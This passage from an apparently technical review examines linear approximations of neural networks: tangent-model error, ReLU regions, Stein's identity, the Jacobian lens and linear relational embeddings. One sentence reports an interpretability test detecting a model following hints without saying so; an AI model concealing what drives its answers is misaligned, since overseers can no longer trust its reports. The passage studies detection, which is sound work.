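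The next table compares three networks that have the same M, and so the same bound. It assumes independent normal inputs and a constant Hessian.

| Where the network curves | Average remainder | Standard deviation of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| M in one direction, none elsewhere | 0.5M | 0.7M |
| M in half the directions, −M in the other half | 0 | 20M |
| M in every direction | 392M | 20M |

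The middle row shows that the average-error formula can give zero even when the tangent model is badly wrong for most individual inputs. Upward and downward curvature cancel in the average, so tr(HΣ) is zero and f(μ) is the correct mean output.

Many networks are closer to the first row than the last. In a network with one hidden layer, only the directions of the hidden units' weight vectors can contribute curvature. With 784 inputs and 50 hidden units, at least 734 independent directions have no effect on the output, so moving any distance along them adds no error to the linear model.

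The error depends on how the data are spread as well as on how the network curves. Real features usually vary a lot in a few directions and little in most others, and strong curvature in a direction adds little error if the inputs rarely vary that way. The tanh network curves twice as strongly along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). A step of (0.1, 0.1) gives an error of 0.030, and a step of equal length, (0.1, −0.1), gives 0.015. The tangent model would therefore suit a dataset spread along (1, −1) better than one spread equally widely along (1, 1).

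Checking this doesn't require the full Hessian, which would have 614,656 entries for 784 inputs. The curvature along a particular displacement δ is approximately

δᵀHδ ≈ [f(μ + hδ) − 2f(μ) + f(μ − hδ)] / h²

for a small step h. That takes two extra runs of the network per data point, and half the average over the data is an estimate of ½tr(HΣ).

### ReLU networks

These curvature formulas don't work for a ReLU network because its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. The tangent model's error comes entirely from units that switch on or off between μ and x.

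An input's activation pattern is the record of which units are on for that input. Across neighbouring inputs that share a pattern, each ReLU either always passes its sum through or always returns zero, so the network is exactly affine. OpenBox, a 2018 method, used this to write out the exact linear classifier that such a network applies to any given input. Each pattern holds within a flat-sided region, and one unit's sum is zero along each side. The network's slopes jump when the input crosses a side.

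The distance from μ to the side where a unit switches on or off is the size of the unit's sum at μ divided by the length of the sum's gradient. In the two-unit ReLU network from the first section, the sums at the mean input (2, 1) are 2 and 1, and both gradients have length √2. The sides are therefore 1.41 and 0.71 away, and the tangent model is exact for any displacement shorter than 0.71. On the line from (2, 1) through (1, 2), the second unit switches off at (1.5, 1.5). The error is zero up to that point, then grows in proportion to the distance past it, reaching 2 at (1, 2) and 6 at (0, 3).

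In a large network, the path from the mean to a typical input crosses many boundaries where the slope jumps. If the jumps all bend the output the same way, the output approximates a smooth curve, and the error again grows roughly with the square of the distance from the mean. If the jumps have random signs, they partly cancel, and the error grows more slowly, at about the distance to the power of 1.5.

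The region around μ where the tangent model is exact is usually tiny. If the distances from μ to a thousand boundaries were distributed like the absolute values of standard normal draws, the nearest boundary would typically be about 0.001 away. But crossing it would change the contribution of only one unit in a thousand, so the size of the exact region is a poor guide to how far from μ the tangent model is useful.

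A better guide is the size of each unit's sum at μ relative to how much that sum varies over the data. Units whose sums are close to zero at μ cause most of the error. Suppose a unit's sum is normally distributed. If its value at μ is one standard deviation from zero, the unit switches for 16 percent of inputs, and the tangent model's value for the unit's average output is off by 0.083 standard deviations. At two standard deviations, the unit switches for only 2.3 percent of inputs and that error falls to 0.0085.

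### Measured ranges for leaky ReLU networks

In *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, Diamzon and Venturi (2025) tested how well a tangent model at the mean input predicts the distribution of a network's outputs. Their networks use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. They trained the networks to imitate an operation that turns one function into another, representing each function by its values at 31 points. They then added independent noise between −β and β to each of the 31 values of a fixed mean input.

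In this case, the tangent model predicts that the average output is f(μ) and that the variance of each output is β²/3, the variance of the noise, times the sum of that output's squared slopes. Diamzon and Venturi compared the model's predictions with 100,000 runs of the network. The distributions agreed closely at β = 0.1. From β = 1 they saw a slight mismatch, with heavier tails in some of the network's output distributions. At β = 1.5 the predicted correlations between outputs were still within 0.05 of the simulated ones.

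They attribute this to the way errors pass through the network. A unit contributes an error only if its sum changes sign, and the error is then proportional to how far past zero the sum has gone. They argue that these errors tend to cancel in later layers, and found smaller errors in deeper networks. The evidence for the effect of depth is thin, though, because it comes only from networks of one, five and 20 layers trained on the same kind of task.

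A linear model can also get the average and spread of the network's outputs right and still be wrong about which inputs produce the high ones. Such a model is good enough for error bars, but not for explaining a particular output.

The task was also unusually favourable for predicting the average. The operation that the networks were approximating has a linear part and a quadratic part, which multiplies the input function by its own slope. The noise is equally strong at matching points on the left and right of the interval, and this symmetry makes the quadratic noise term average to exactly zero. The operation's output at the mean input therefore equals its mean output. Most functions have no such symmetry, and for them the average error of −½tr(HΣ) remains.

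In *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, Adams and Venturi (2026) repeat the observation that linearisation gives accurate statistics for relatively large perturbations, then show where it fails. They trained a leaky ReLU network to advance the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection, by 0.01 time units per step. To forecast further ahead, they fed each output back in as the next input. They started with a small uncertainty in the state and in the network's weights, and used the Jacobian at each step to calculate how that uncertainty would spread.

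The linear calculation first overestimated the variance, then became unstable at about t = 2, after some 200 steps. For comparison, a small initial error in this system takes about 5.1 time units to grow a hundredfold. The calculation failed even though Adams and Venturi recomputed the Jacobian at the new mean at every step. Moving the expansion point with the mean doesn't help once the possible states have spread too far from the mean.

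They solved the problem by using many expansion points. They followed 1,000 states, each with its own linear model, and drew new states from the predicted distributions every 20 steps, so each model had to cover only a small region. The results closely matched a simulation with 3,000 samples over the whole forecast, and 100 states worked about as well. Using 10 to 20 linear models without redrawing brought no significant improvement. When they left too many steps between redraws, the local uncertainties outgrew the range in which the linear models were accurate, and the instability returned.

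### Measured ranges for language models

The best direct measurement for a large language model covers a much smaller range. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how transformer layers partly undo what the previous layer added to the hidden state. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries. They computed the next layer's Jacobian at a token's hidden state to find which parts of an addition that layer cancels.

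They also checked whether the Jacobian was accurate. They changed the layer's input by α times the previous layer's contribution, for α between −0.5 and 0.5, and compared the layer's actual response with the linear prediction. Across 46 randomly chosen Jacobians, the error was consistently around 5 percent of the change in the layer's output when α was smaller than 0.1 in size. If the curvature stayed the same further out, this relative error would grow in proportion to the size of α and reach about 25 percent at 0.5.

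Patrawala and colleagues considered a 5 percent error good enough for their purpose, but their main use of the Jacobian goes well beyond the range that figure covers. They took the fifty directions in which the previous layer's contribution was strongest, which together account for at least 15 percent of its variance. Many of these had eigenvalues near −1 (using a symmetrised version of the Jacobian), meaning that the next layer subtracts about as much along them as the previous one added. They read this as complete reversal in those directions, which applies the linear model to the contribution at its full size, ten times the range with the 5 percent error. They have some separate support for this conclusion, because when they scaled the actual contribution anywhere from zero to double its normal size, the next layer's tendency to oppose it changed almost linearly, and it weakened only at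 much larger sizes.

Each of these Jacobians used a real token's hidden state as the expansion point. A tangent model at an average hidden state has to approximate points much further from its expansion point. A hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding and the contributions of all earlier layers, so a real state probably differs from the average by many times a tenth of one layer's contribution. The 5 percent figure is therefore probably far too optimistic for an expansion around the mean, and it covers only one layer.

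### Linear models that are exact for one input

Some linear models of entire language models reproduce the output almost perfectly, which seems to contradict the growth in error described above. To build one, the analyst freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors, as described in the previous section. The analyst also freezes each activation function by replacing it with multiplication by a constant, the ratio of its output to its input when the model runs on the chosen text. Only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so the whole model becomes linear. Its matrix of slopes is called the "detached Jacobian", after the software command that excludes a value from differentiation.

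The detached Jacobian reproduces the output for that text up to rounding error, but it does so by construction, since any function can be written as a ratio times its input. The match is therefore not evidence that the model is nearly linear. The frozen ratios also differ from the slopes. In the tanh network, the ratio at the mean input is 0.46212/0.5 = 0.924, while the slope is 0.786. Freezing the ratios gives the linear model 2.773x₁ + 0.924x₂, which has no intercept and is exact at (0.5, 0). At (0.6, 0.1) its error is 0.085, nearly three times that of the tangent model. At (0.51, 0.01), ten times closer to the mean, the tangent model's error is about a hundred times smaller than at (0.6, 0.1), while the frozen model's error is only about 15 times smaller.

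The frozen matrix therefore has to be recomputed for every new text. It can show how the model combined the parts of one input, but it poorly predicts how changing that input would affect the output.

In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) built such an operator for complete transformers, with a weight from every entry of every input token to every entry of every output token. For a text of 128 tokens and hidden states of 768 entries, that is nearly ten billion weights, so they computed only those leading to a single output position. They tested the operator by masking the tokens it ranked as most important and measuring how much the model's final hidden state changed. Its rankings beat those based on simpler combinations of attention weights on BERT, a text model, and DeiT, an image model, but the results were less clear for models that generate text. These tests assess which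 parts of an input matter at the expansion point, and give little evidence of how far from that point the operator stays accurate.

Atad and colleagues also give a bound on that distance. Let T be the operator for an input X, F the transformer and ε a change to the input. Since the operator is exact at X, its error at X + ε is Tε minus the transformer's actual change, and it follows that

error ≤ ‖T‖ · ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

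This bound is correct but weak. Its last term is the size of the actual change, so it always allows an error at least as large as the change. Even a model that predicted no change would satisfy it. The bound also shrinks only in proportion to ‖ε‖, while the tangent model's shrinks in proportion to ‖ε‖². The paper's limit on ‖T‖ is a product of factors from every layer, one of which grows with the square root of the text's length, so the limit can become very large in a deep model.

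Their experiment on factual relations shows more about how far a linear model can be used from the inputs it was built on. For each relation, such as that between an occupation and its usual workplace, they averaged the linear operators from three examples and applied the result to new examples in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. They measured faithfulness, the share of inputs on which the linear model gives the same top answer as the network. On most relations the averaged operator scored higher than an earlier method based on ordinary Jacobians. Some operators can therefore work on closely related inputs, but the conditions were favourable because all the examples of a relation had the same number of tokens and the correct answer had to be among the model's top 20 predictions. On the relation between occupations and ages, both methods did little better than guessing.

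## Choosing between the slope at the mean, the average slope and a fitted line

The tangent model takes all its slopes from one point, which may behave quite unlike the places where the data lie. Two alternatives use the whole dataset. The averaged Jacobian is the mean of the Jacobians at many data points, and the least-squares line is the affine function with the smallest mean squared error against the network's outputs. Each method produces one coefficient per input, so it is easy to treat the results as interchangeable. But they answer different questions:

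- **Slope at the mean:** how would the output change if an input at the mean moved slightly?
- **Average slope:** how would the average output change if every input in the data moved slightly, by the same amount?
- **Least-squares slope:** how much higher does the output tend to be for inputs that are one unit higher?

### One function with three slopes

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to separate the three answers:

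f(x) = tanh(2x − 2) + tanh(2x + 2)

The network's output climbs from −2 to 0 around x = −1, stays nearly level around x = 0, and climbs from 0 to 2 around x = 1. If half the data lie at x = −1 and half at x = 1, the mean input is 0, in the middle of the level part.

At x = 0 the two hidden units receive −2 and 2, where tanh is almost flat. Each contributes 2 · 0.0707 = 0.141, so the slope at the mean is 0.28. At x = 1 one unit receives 0, where tanh is steepest, and contributes a slope of 2, while the other receives 4 and contributes 0.003. The slope at x = −1 is the same by symmetry, so the average slope is 2.00. The least-squares slope is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. The outputs at the two data points are −0.999 and 0.999, so the covariance is 0.999, the variance is 1, and the least-squares slope is 1.00.

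The next table uses each slope to predict three changes in the output.

| Slope | Moving the input from 0 to 0.1 | Raising all the data by 0.1 (average output) | Moving the input from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean, 0.28 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.57 |
| Average, 2.00 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 4.01 |
| Least-squares, 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.00 |
| Actual change | 0.029 | 0.198 | 2.00 |

Each slope is accurate for its own question and badly wrong for the other two. The average slope is also accurate only for small changes. If all the data rise by 1 instead of 0.1, the average output rises by 0.98, about half of what the average slope predicts.

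An averaged Jacobian has no intercept, so making predictions with it requires adding one. Squared error is smallest when the line passes through the mean input and the mean output. Even with that intercept, its predictions for these data are worse than the tangent model's.

The three slopes agree when the network is affine over the data, and sometimes when it isn't. For example, the slope of a quadratic function changes at a constant rate, so its average over any dataset equals the slope at the mean. The least-squares slope also matches if the data are symmetric about their mean.

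### Stein's identity

For normally distributed (Gaussian) inputs, the average slope equals the least-squares slope however much the network curves. The statistician Charles Stein published this result in 1981. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive it with integration by parts. With one input whose probability density is p,

E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx

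where E means the average over the data. This moves the derivative from the network to the density, and it requires f(x)p(x) to shrink to zero far from the data. Now let s(x) = p′(x)/p(x), the slope of the logarithm of the density, which statisticians call the score. The score is positive where the density is rising and negative where it is falling. Since p′ = p · s,

E[f′(x)] = −E[f(x) s(x)]

This holds for any smooth density. The logarithm of a normal density with mean μ and variance σ² is a constant minus (x − μ)²/(2σ²), so its score is −(x − μ)/σ². Substituting this score gives

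E[f′(x)] = E[f(x)(x − μ)]/σ² = Cov(f(x), x)/Var(x)

and the right-hand side is the least-squares slope. The same steps for many inputs give

E[J(x)] = Cov(f(x), x) Σ⁻¹ = W*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and W* is the least-squares line's matrix of slopes.

The staircase function illustrates the identity. If its inputs follow a normal distribution with the same mean (0) and variance (1) as before, many of them fall on the level parts. The average slope drops from 2.00 to 0.96, and the least-squares slope is also 0.96. The slope at the mean is still 0.28.

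Assuming Gaussian data therefore doesn't justify using the slope at the mean, which doesn't appear in the identity. For a single ReLU, max(x, 0), with standard normal inputs, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 0.5, but the slope is undefined at the mean, where the function has a kink.

### The bias when inputs are not Gaussian

For other distributions, Yan and colleagues split the score into the part a Gaussian would have and a leftover part r:

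s(x) = −Σ⁻¹(x − μ) + r(x)

Putting this into the general identity gives the exact difference between the two slopes:

W* − E[J(x)] = E[(f(x) − E[f(x)]) r(x)ᵀ]

The bias is the covariance between the network's output and the departure from a Gaussian density. It is zero if the inputs are Gaussian or the network is affine, so a large bias requires both a curved network and non-Gaussian data.

The staircase with its two groups of data has both. The formula needs a smooth density, so we give each group a small spread. As the spread shrinks, the bias approaches 1.00 − 2.00 = −1.00. The average slope describes how the output changes within a group, while the least-squares slope mostly describes the difference between the groups.

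Yan and colleagues also estimate the total error of a linear model that uses the averaged Jacobian. They add the squared error of the best affine function to the squared size of the bias, assuming that the two are uncorrelated. That assumption is unnecessary, because a least-squares line's errors are always uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs. But the bias does need weighting by the covariance of the inputs, since a wrong slope matters more in a direction where the data vary widely. With B for the bias and the best intercept, the exact result is

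mean squared error = (error of the least-squares line) + tr(BΣBᵀ)

In their measurements on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, both sources of error shrank as the starting layer moved closer to the output. They describe the work as in progress.

The bias formula gives no reason to choose the slope at the mean either, because it compares only the average slope and the fitted line. The gap between the slope at the mean and the average slope depends on how the slopes change across the data. For one input with a small spread, the average slope exceeds the slope at the mean by about half the network's third derivative at μ times the variance of the input. In the staircase, this estimate is 2.02 for both datasets, because they have the same mean and variance. The true gap is 1.72 for the two groups and 0.68 for the normal distribution, a difference that derivatives at μ don't reflect.

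### Marginal effects in statistics

Statisticians have faced the same choice for decades. Besides the marginal effect at the means, they use the average marginal effect, which is the slope calculated for each person in the data and then averaged.

The difference can be large even in a simple logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a linear score. Suppose a feature's coefficient is 1, and half the people in the data have a logit of −3 and half have +3. The average logit is 0, which gives a probability of 0.5, so the marginal effect at the means is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. But everyone in the data has a probability near 0.05 or 0.95, where the slope is 0.045. The slope at the mean is therefore more than five times too high for all of them, whereas in the staircase it was seven times too low, so no standard correction could fix both.

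In *Behind the Curve*, Hanmer and Kalkan (2013) urged political scientists to calculate the effect for each person as observed and average the results, instead of calculating the effect for an average case. Their main argument is that the research usually aims to learn about an average effect in a population. They also showed, with an empirical example and simulations, that the two approaches can lead to different conclusions.

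Scholbeck and colleagues object to the average slope as well, arguing that no single number should summarise a feature's effect in a nonlinear model. They suggest dividing the inputs into regions and averaging within each one. They also prefer measuring how much the output changes over a finite step to taking a derivative. In the staircase, raising x from −1 to 0 increases the output by 1.00, but extrapolating from the slope at −1 would give an increase of 2.00.

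The average slope also depends on which cases it includes. A June 2026 paper by Curran, Meyer and Wu is about averages taken over the wrong subpopulation. In the staircase example, adding a third group of the same size at x = 0 lowers the average slope from 2.00 to 1.43, although the network, the slope at the mean and the slope of the fitted line all stay the same. Like the mean, the average slope should therefore cover only the inputs that need explaining.

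### The Jacobian lens

The main current use of averaged slopes is the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding out what a language model's hidden states represent. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For a hidden state in the middle of the model, the lens ranks the tokens that the state tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text.

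The lens for layer ℓ is one square matrix:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final hidden state at the same position or a later one. The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, from text similar to the model's training data. The calculation for each sequence goes as follows:

1. Run the model and store its hidden states.
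2. Choose one entry of the final hidden state and add up its values over all positions.
3. Run one backward pass, which gives the slopes of that sum with respect to every earlier hidden state, in all layers at once.
4. Average these slopes over positions to get one row of each layer's matrix.
5. Repeat for every other entry of the final hidden state.

A model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries needs 4,096 backward passes per sequence. The last step is to average the matrices over the sequences. Gurnee and colleagues stopped one layer before the end for their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the results.

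To read a hidden state h, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's own final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, which maps the model's final hidden state to a logit for every token, and norm is the final normalisation. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the hidden state associated with one token.

The Jacobian for a single text reflects both what the hidden state generally makes the model likely to output and how the model uses that state in that particular text. Averaging Jacobians across texts is meant to keep only the general tendency. Linear relational embeddings, an earlier method for representing factual relations, also average Jacobians.

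The lens multiplies the matrix by the whole hidden state, whereas a tangent model would multiply it by the state's displacement from an expansion point and add a constant. The lens is therefore meant to rank tokens rather than predict the model's output.

The rankings can reveal intermediate steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Opus 4.5 was completing "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 highest about 71 percent of the way through the layers, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

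### The average slope and a fitted line in language models

Gurnee and colleagues also compared their lens with the tuned lens, an older tool that fits an affine map for each layer. This is close to comparing average slopes with a fitted line. The tuned lens minimises the difference between two probability distributions rather than squared error, but both are fitted to predict the output. The comparison also included the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to the intermediate hidden state, as if J_ℓ were the identity matrix.

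Of the three, the fitted map best predicted the model's next token at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst, and did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

The result reversed when the task was to find an intermediate concept that the model needed to reach its answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts more reliably than either alternative on all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On a prompt where the model had to identify the planet Mars to reach "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model. On multi-step questions, removing a concept's direction from the hidden state also changed the output about twice as much when the direction came from the Jacobian lens.

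These results are consistent with what each method measures. A fitted line uses anything that correlates with the final output, including clues about an answer the model has not yet computed, whereas an average slope measures how a small change in the hidden state affects the output. In the first third of the layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant term, which is the same for every input.

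The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between slopes and fits, though, because the Jacobian lens covers later positions while the tuned lens covers only the next token. Versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly on these tests, so much of the advantage may come from including later tokens.

A variant called the template lens gives a closer comparison. For each word, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states at points where the word was about to appear, subtracted the overall mean and multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix. This is the fitted side of Stein's identity, with the probability of the word as the output. They note that the hidden states aren't Gaussian, so the identity is only a rough justification. The template lens performed about as well as the Jacobian lens on single-token concepts, but it sometimes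 produced the answer prematurely in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Its advantage is that it also works for multi-token words, such as "photosynthesis".

### Evidence from interventions

A readable list of tokens doesn't prove that the model uses the directions behind them. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in the hidden state. They measured how much of two tokens' lens directions the state contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged.

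Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens, but not in the prompt or the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

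The direction for "spider" may also contain some of the direction for "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, by a median of about 17 percent of its depth, which suggests that they act on a step before the answer.

Another experiment tested whether lens directions matter more than other parts of the hidden state. For 90 questions, each intermediate concept's direction was found without the lens, by comparing average hidden states, and then split into two parts. One part was a combination of up to 25 lens directions, which usually accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of cases, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent.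 When the lens part was held at its original value, swapping the remainder worked in only 6 percent of cases, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the lens directions later in the network.

Swaps are less dependable in other settings. In a test with 16 kinds of question, such as the capital or language of a country, 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength and 101 worked at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between numbers did. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may do its arithmetic on small numbers elsewhere, or represent those numbers in directions that the lens misses.

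Outside researchers who received an early draft reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. This is consistent with the original study, in which a lens averaged over ten prompts outperformed the other two lenses. The outside researchers found the swaps of intermediate concepts especially convincing, but warned that an averaged Jacobian will contain noise, which is likely to matter more when changing a hidden state than when reading it. They considered the lens more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

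A small test on Qwen2.5-7B gives some support to that caution. It used the lens to detect when a model was following hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, and a method based only on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance.

The lens has other known limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that it works mainly on single tokens and becomes uninformative in late layers, where it only repeats the upcoming output. In roughly the first third of the layers, its token lists are mostly noise. Even so, researchers have started using it to describe directions they found by other means. For example, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks the vocabulary by how well each token's lens direction matches the direction being described.

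### What survives averaging

Even when the lens works, it isn't obvious why an average of so many different Jacobians should mean anything. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the matrices being averaged. Suppose that in one text the model multiplies changes along one direction by 1 and changes along another by 0.1, and that in a second text these factors are swapped. The average multiplies both by 0.55, which hides the tenfold difference between the two directions in each text.

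Ostrow and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of dimensions, then look for the effect in four open-weight models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. For each model they calculated 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, using 96 texts that ranged from Wikipedia articles to recipes. They compared the matrices by their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions. In a two-dimensional plot of these values, the average Jacobian lay visibly apart from the individual ones. This supports the objection, but it doesn't show how much the difference affects the tokens the lens lists.

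The slope at the mean avoids this problem because J(μ) is the network's actual Jacobian at one point. However, the network may never receive an input like μ.

To explain what the lens does pick up, Ostrow and colleagues write the strength of the averaged response to a small change in direction v as a product:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

- **Magnitude, a(v),** is the average size of the response, over all contexts and later positions.
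- **Lag coherence, ρ_τ(v),** is the fraction of that size left after averaging over later positions in the same text. It is low if the response keeps changing direction from one token to the next.
- **Context coherence, ρ_c(v),** is the fraction left after also averaging over contexts. It is low if the same change has different effects in different texts.

For example, if a response always has size 2 and is steady across positions, but points the opposite way in a quarter of contexts, cancellation reduces the averaged response to size 1. The lens therefore favours directions with large, lasting and consistent effects. A topic that stays relevant for a whole paragraph should shrink less under averaging than a grammatical detail that changes with every word.

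The formula holds by definition, but the theory also makes the empirical claim that these three quantities explain what the lens finds. Some of Gurnee and colleagues' results fit this claim. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared at the top of the lens in the middle of the copied text, as expected for a concept that stays active across many positions. They also found that the lens directions active at any one time never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the hidden states. These findings are compatible because a direction can strongly and consistently affect the output even if the hidden states vary little along it.

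Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers. They trained the models on artificial sequences produced by three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states, and changed one property of the variables at a time. When the variables differed in how long they kept their course before jumping to a random state, the lens ranked the most persistent one first in every training run. When they differed in speed, the lens favoured the ones that stayed still, as predicted, in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. When they differed in context coherence, the lens also ranked them correctly, but with more noise, and the transformers treated the least consistent variable much more consistently than the theory had predicted. These experiments test the mathematics well, but the team acknowledges that it studied only toy models.

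Their version of the lens also leaves out the effect of a hidden state on the output at its own position, which the original includes. Yan and colleagues counted how often an intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens, across all layers and positions of Qwen3-8B. Leaving out same-position effects reduced the count by about 20 percent. Keeping only the fifth of position pairs with the largest Jacobians raised it by 18 percent, but keeping only the top 1 percent lowered it. A plain average is therefore not necessarily the best one for reading concepts, although this evidence comes from one model and lenses built on 200 texts.

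Ostrow and colleagues also doubt that Stein's identity explains the lens. The identity holds for Gaussian inputs, but the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian, and a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues' exact formula allows for non-Gaussian inputs in principle, so the disagreement is about whether the bias is small enough to ignore. Their own measurements suggest that it is larger in early layers. An analyst who wants to treat an averaged Jacobian as a fitted line should therefore calculate both on the same hidden states and compare them.

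## What one linear model has captured, and for which inputs

The Jacobian lens, which averages slopes over all kinds of text, predicts a model's next token poorly. An average over a few closely related prompts can predict it much better. The best-studied example is how language models recall simple facts.

### Eight examples of one relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, "plays the instrument" and trumpet. When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", a middle layer produces a hidden state s at the last token of the name, and the last layer produces a hidden state o, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The many attention and MLP sublayers in between compute o = F(s), where F is a complicated nonlinear function. Hernandez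 and colleagues asked whether one affine map could replace F for every subject of a relation.

They call such a map a linear relational embedding, after an older technique that gave each relation its own matrix. They built it like this:

1. Choose eight subject–object pairs for the relation.
2. For each pair, write a prompt that states the other seven facts and then stops just before the eighth object.
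3. Compute F(sᵢ) and the Jacobian Jᵢ at that subject's hidden state.
4. Average the slopes and the intercepts over the eight prompts:

W = mean of Jᵢ,  b = mean of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

The map Ws + b is the average of eight tangent models, each expanded around the state of a real subject. Hernandez and colleagues never expanded F around the average of the eight states, so their results don't directly test the slope at the mean.

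The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. It includes general knowledge (a company's headquarters), common sense (the colour of a fruit), grammar (a verb's past tense) and stereotypes (the gender a model associates with a job). The main model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers kept only the facts it got right. They repeated the procedure 24 times per relation with different random examples, then measured the map's faithfulness.

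By their count, 48 percent of the relations had a robust map, meaning one that gave the model's own answer for most subjects. Faithfulness averaged 59 percent over all 47 relations, after the slope adjustment described below. The table gives four examples, with the success rate of an editing test.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 93% | 97% |
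| Country to capital | 84% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 78% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41% | 55% |

Rewording the prompt made little difference. Across four ways of asking for a capital, faithfulness stayed between 84 and 87 percent.

Hernandez and colleagues found that the map was more faithful than four simpler ones in every category of relation. Applying the same method to the subject's initial embedding worked badly, which suggests that the early layers have to add facts about the subject before a linear map can extract them. Decoding s directly was also worse, as was adding a fixed vector to s without multiplying s by a matrix.

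The most informative comparison is with a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so eight pairs of states leave the regression almost entirely undetermined, whereas a Jacobian gives the slope in all 4,096 directions at each example. The regression therefore did poorly because it had too few examples, and its result doesn't show that Jacobians work better than regression when data are plentiful.

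The map failed for some relations. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6 percent faithfulness at any layer, although GPT-J correctly named 69 of the executives. The map tended to do worst on relations whose answers are people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model has too many possible names to encode linearly in one layer, but they didn't test this.

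For athletes and their sports, the linear map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17, after which faithfulness collapsed. A suggested explanation is that later layers discard facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. In support of this, the collapse disappeared when the prompt put the sport immediately after the name, making the sport the next word to predict.

### Why the slope needed a multiplier

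The averaged Jacobian W gave too small a slope, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied it by a constant β, making the map βWs + b. With β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject, and average faithfulness was 17 percent. It rose to 43 percent with the unadjusted slope, β = 1, and to 59 percent with β = 2.25, the value they chose for GPT-J.

They also measured the shortfall directly by comparing the actual change in the output state between pairs of subjects with the change that W predicts. The actual change was about 2.5 times larger for athletes and sports, and 4.2 times larger for countries and capitals. The network's slopes must therefore be steeper between the subjects than at them. This is the reverse of the two-group staircase in the previous section, where the data lay on the steep parts and the average slope was too high. Here the subjects seem to lie on the level parts,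 as one would expect if the model's answer for each is already settled.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain how a slope that is too shallow leads to wrong answers. They write the map as a constant plus a part that depends on the subject:

mean of F(sᵢ) + β · mean of [Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

In this version β multiplies only the displacement from the examples, whereas in the original it multiplies all of Ws. If the part that depends on the subject is too small, the constant dominates and the map gives nearly the same object for every subject. Suppose the constant gives "guitar" a logit of 5 and "trumpet" a logit of 4, and the displacement for Miles Davis adds 0.5 to "trumpet". With β = 1, "guitar" has the higher logit, 5 to 4.5, but raising β to 2.25 puts "trumpet" ahead, 5.125 to 5.

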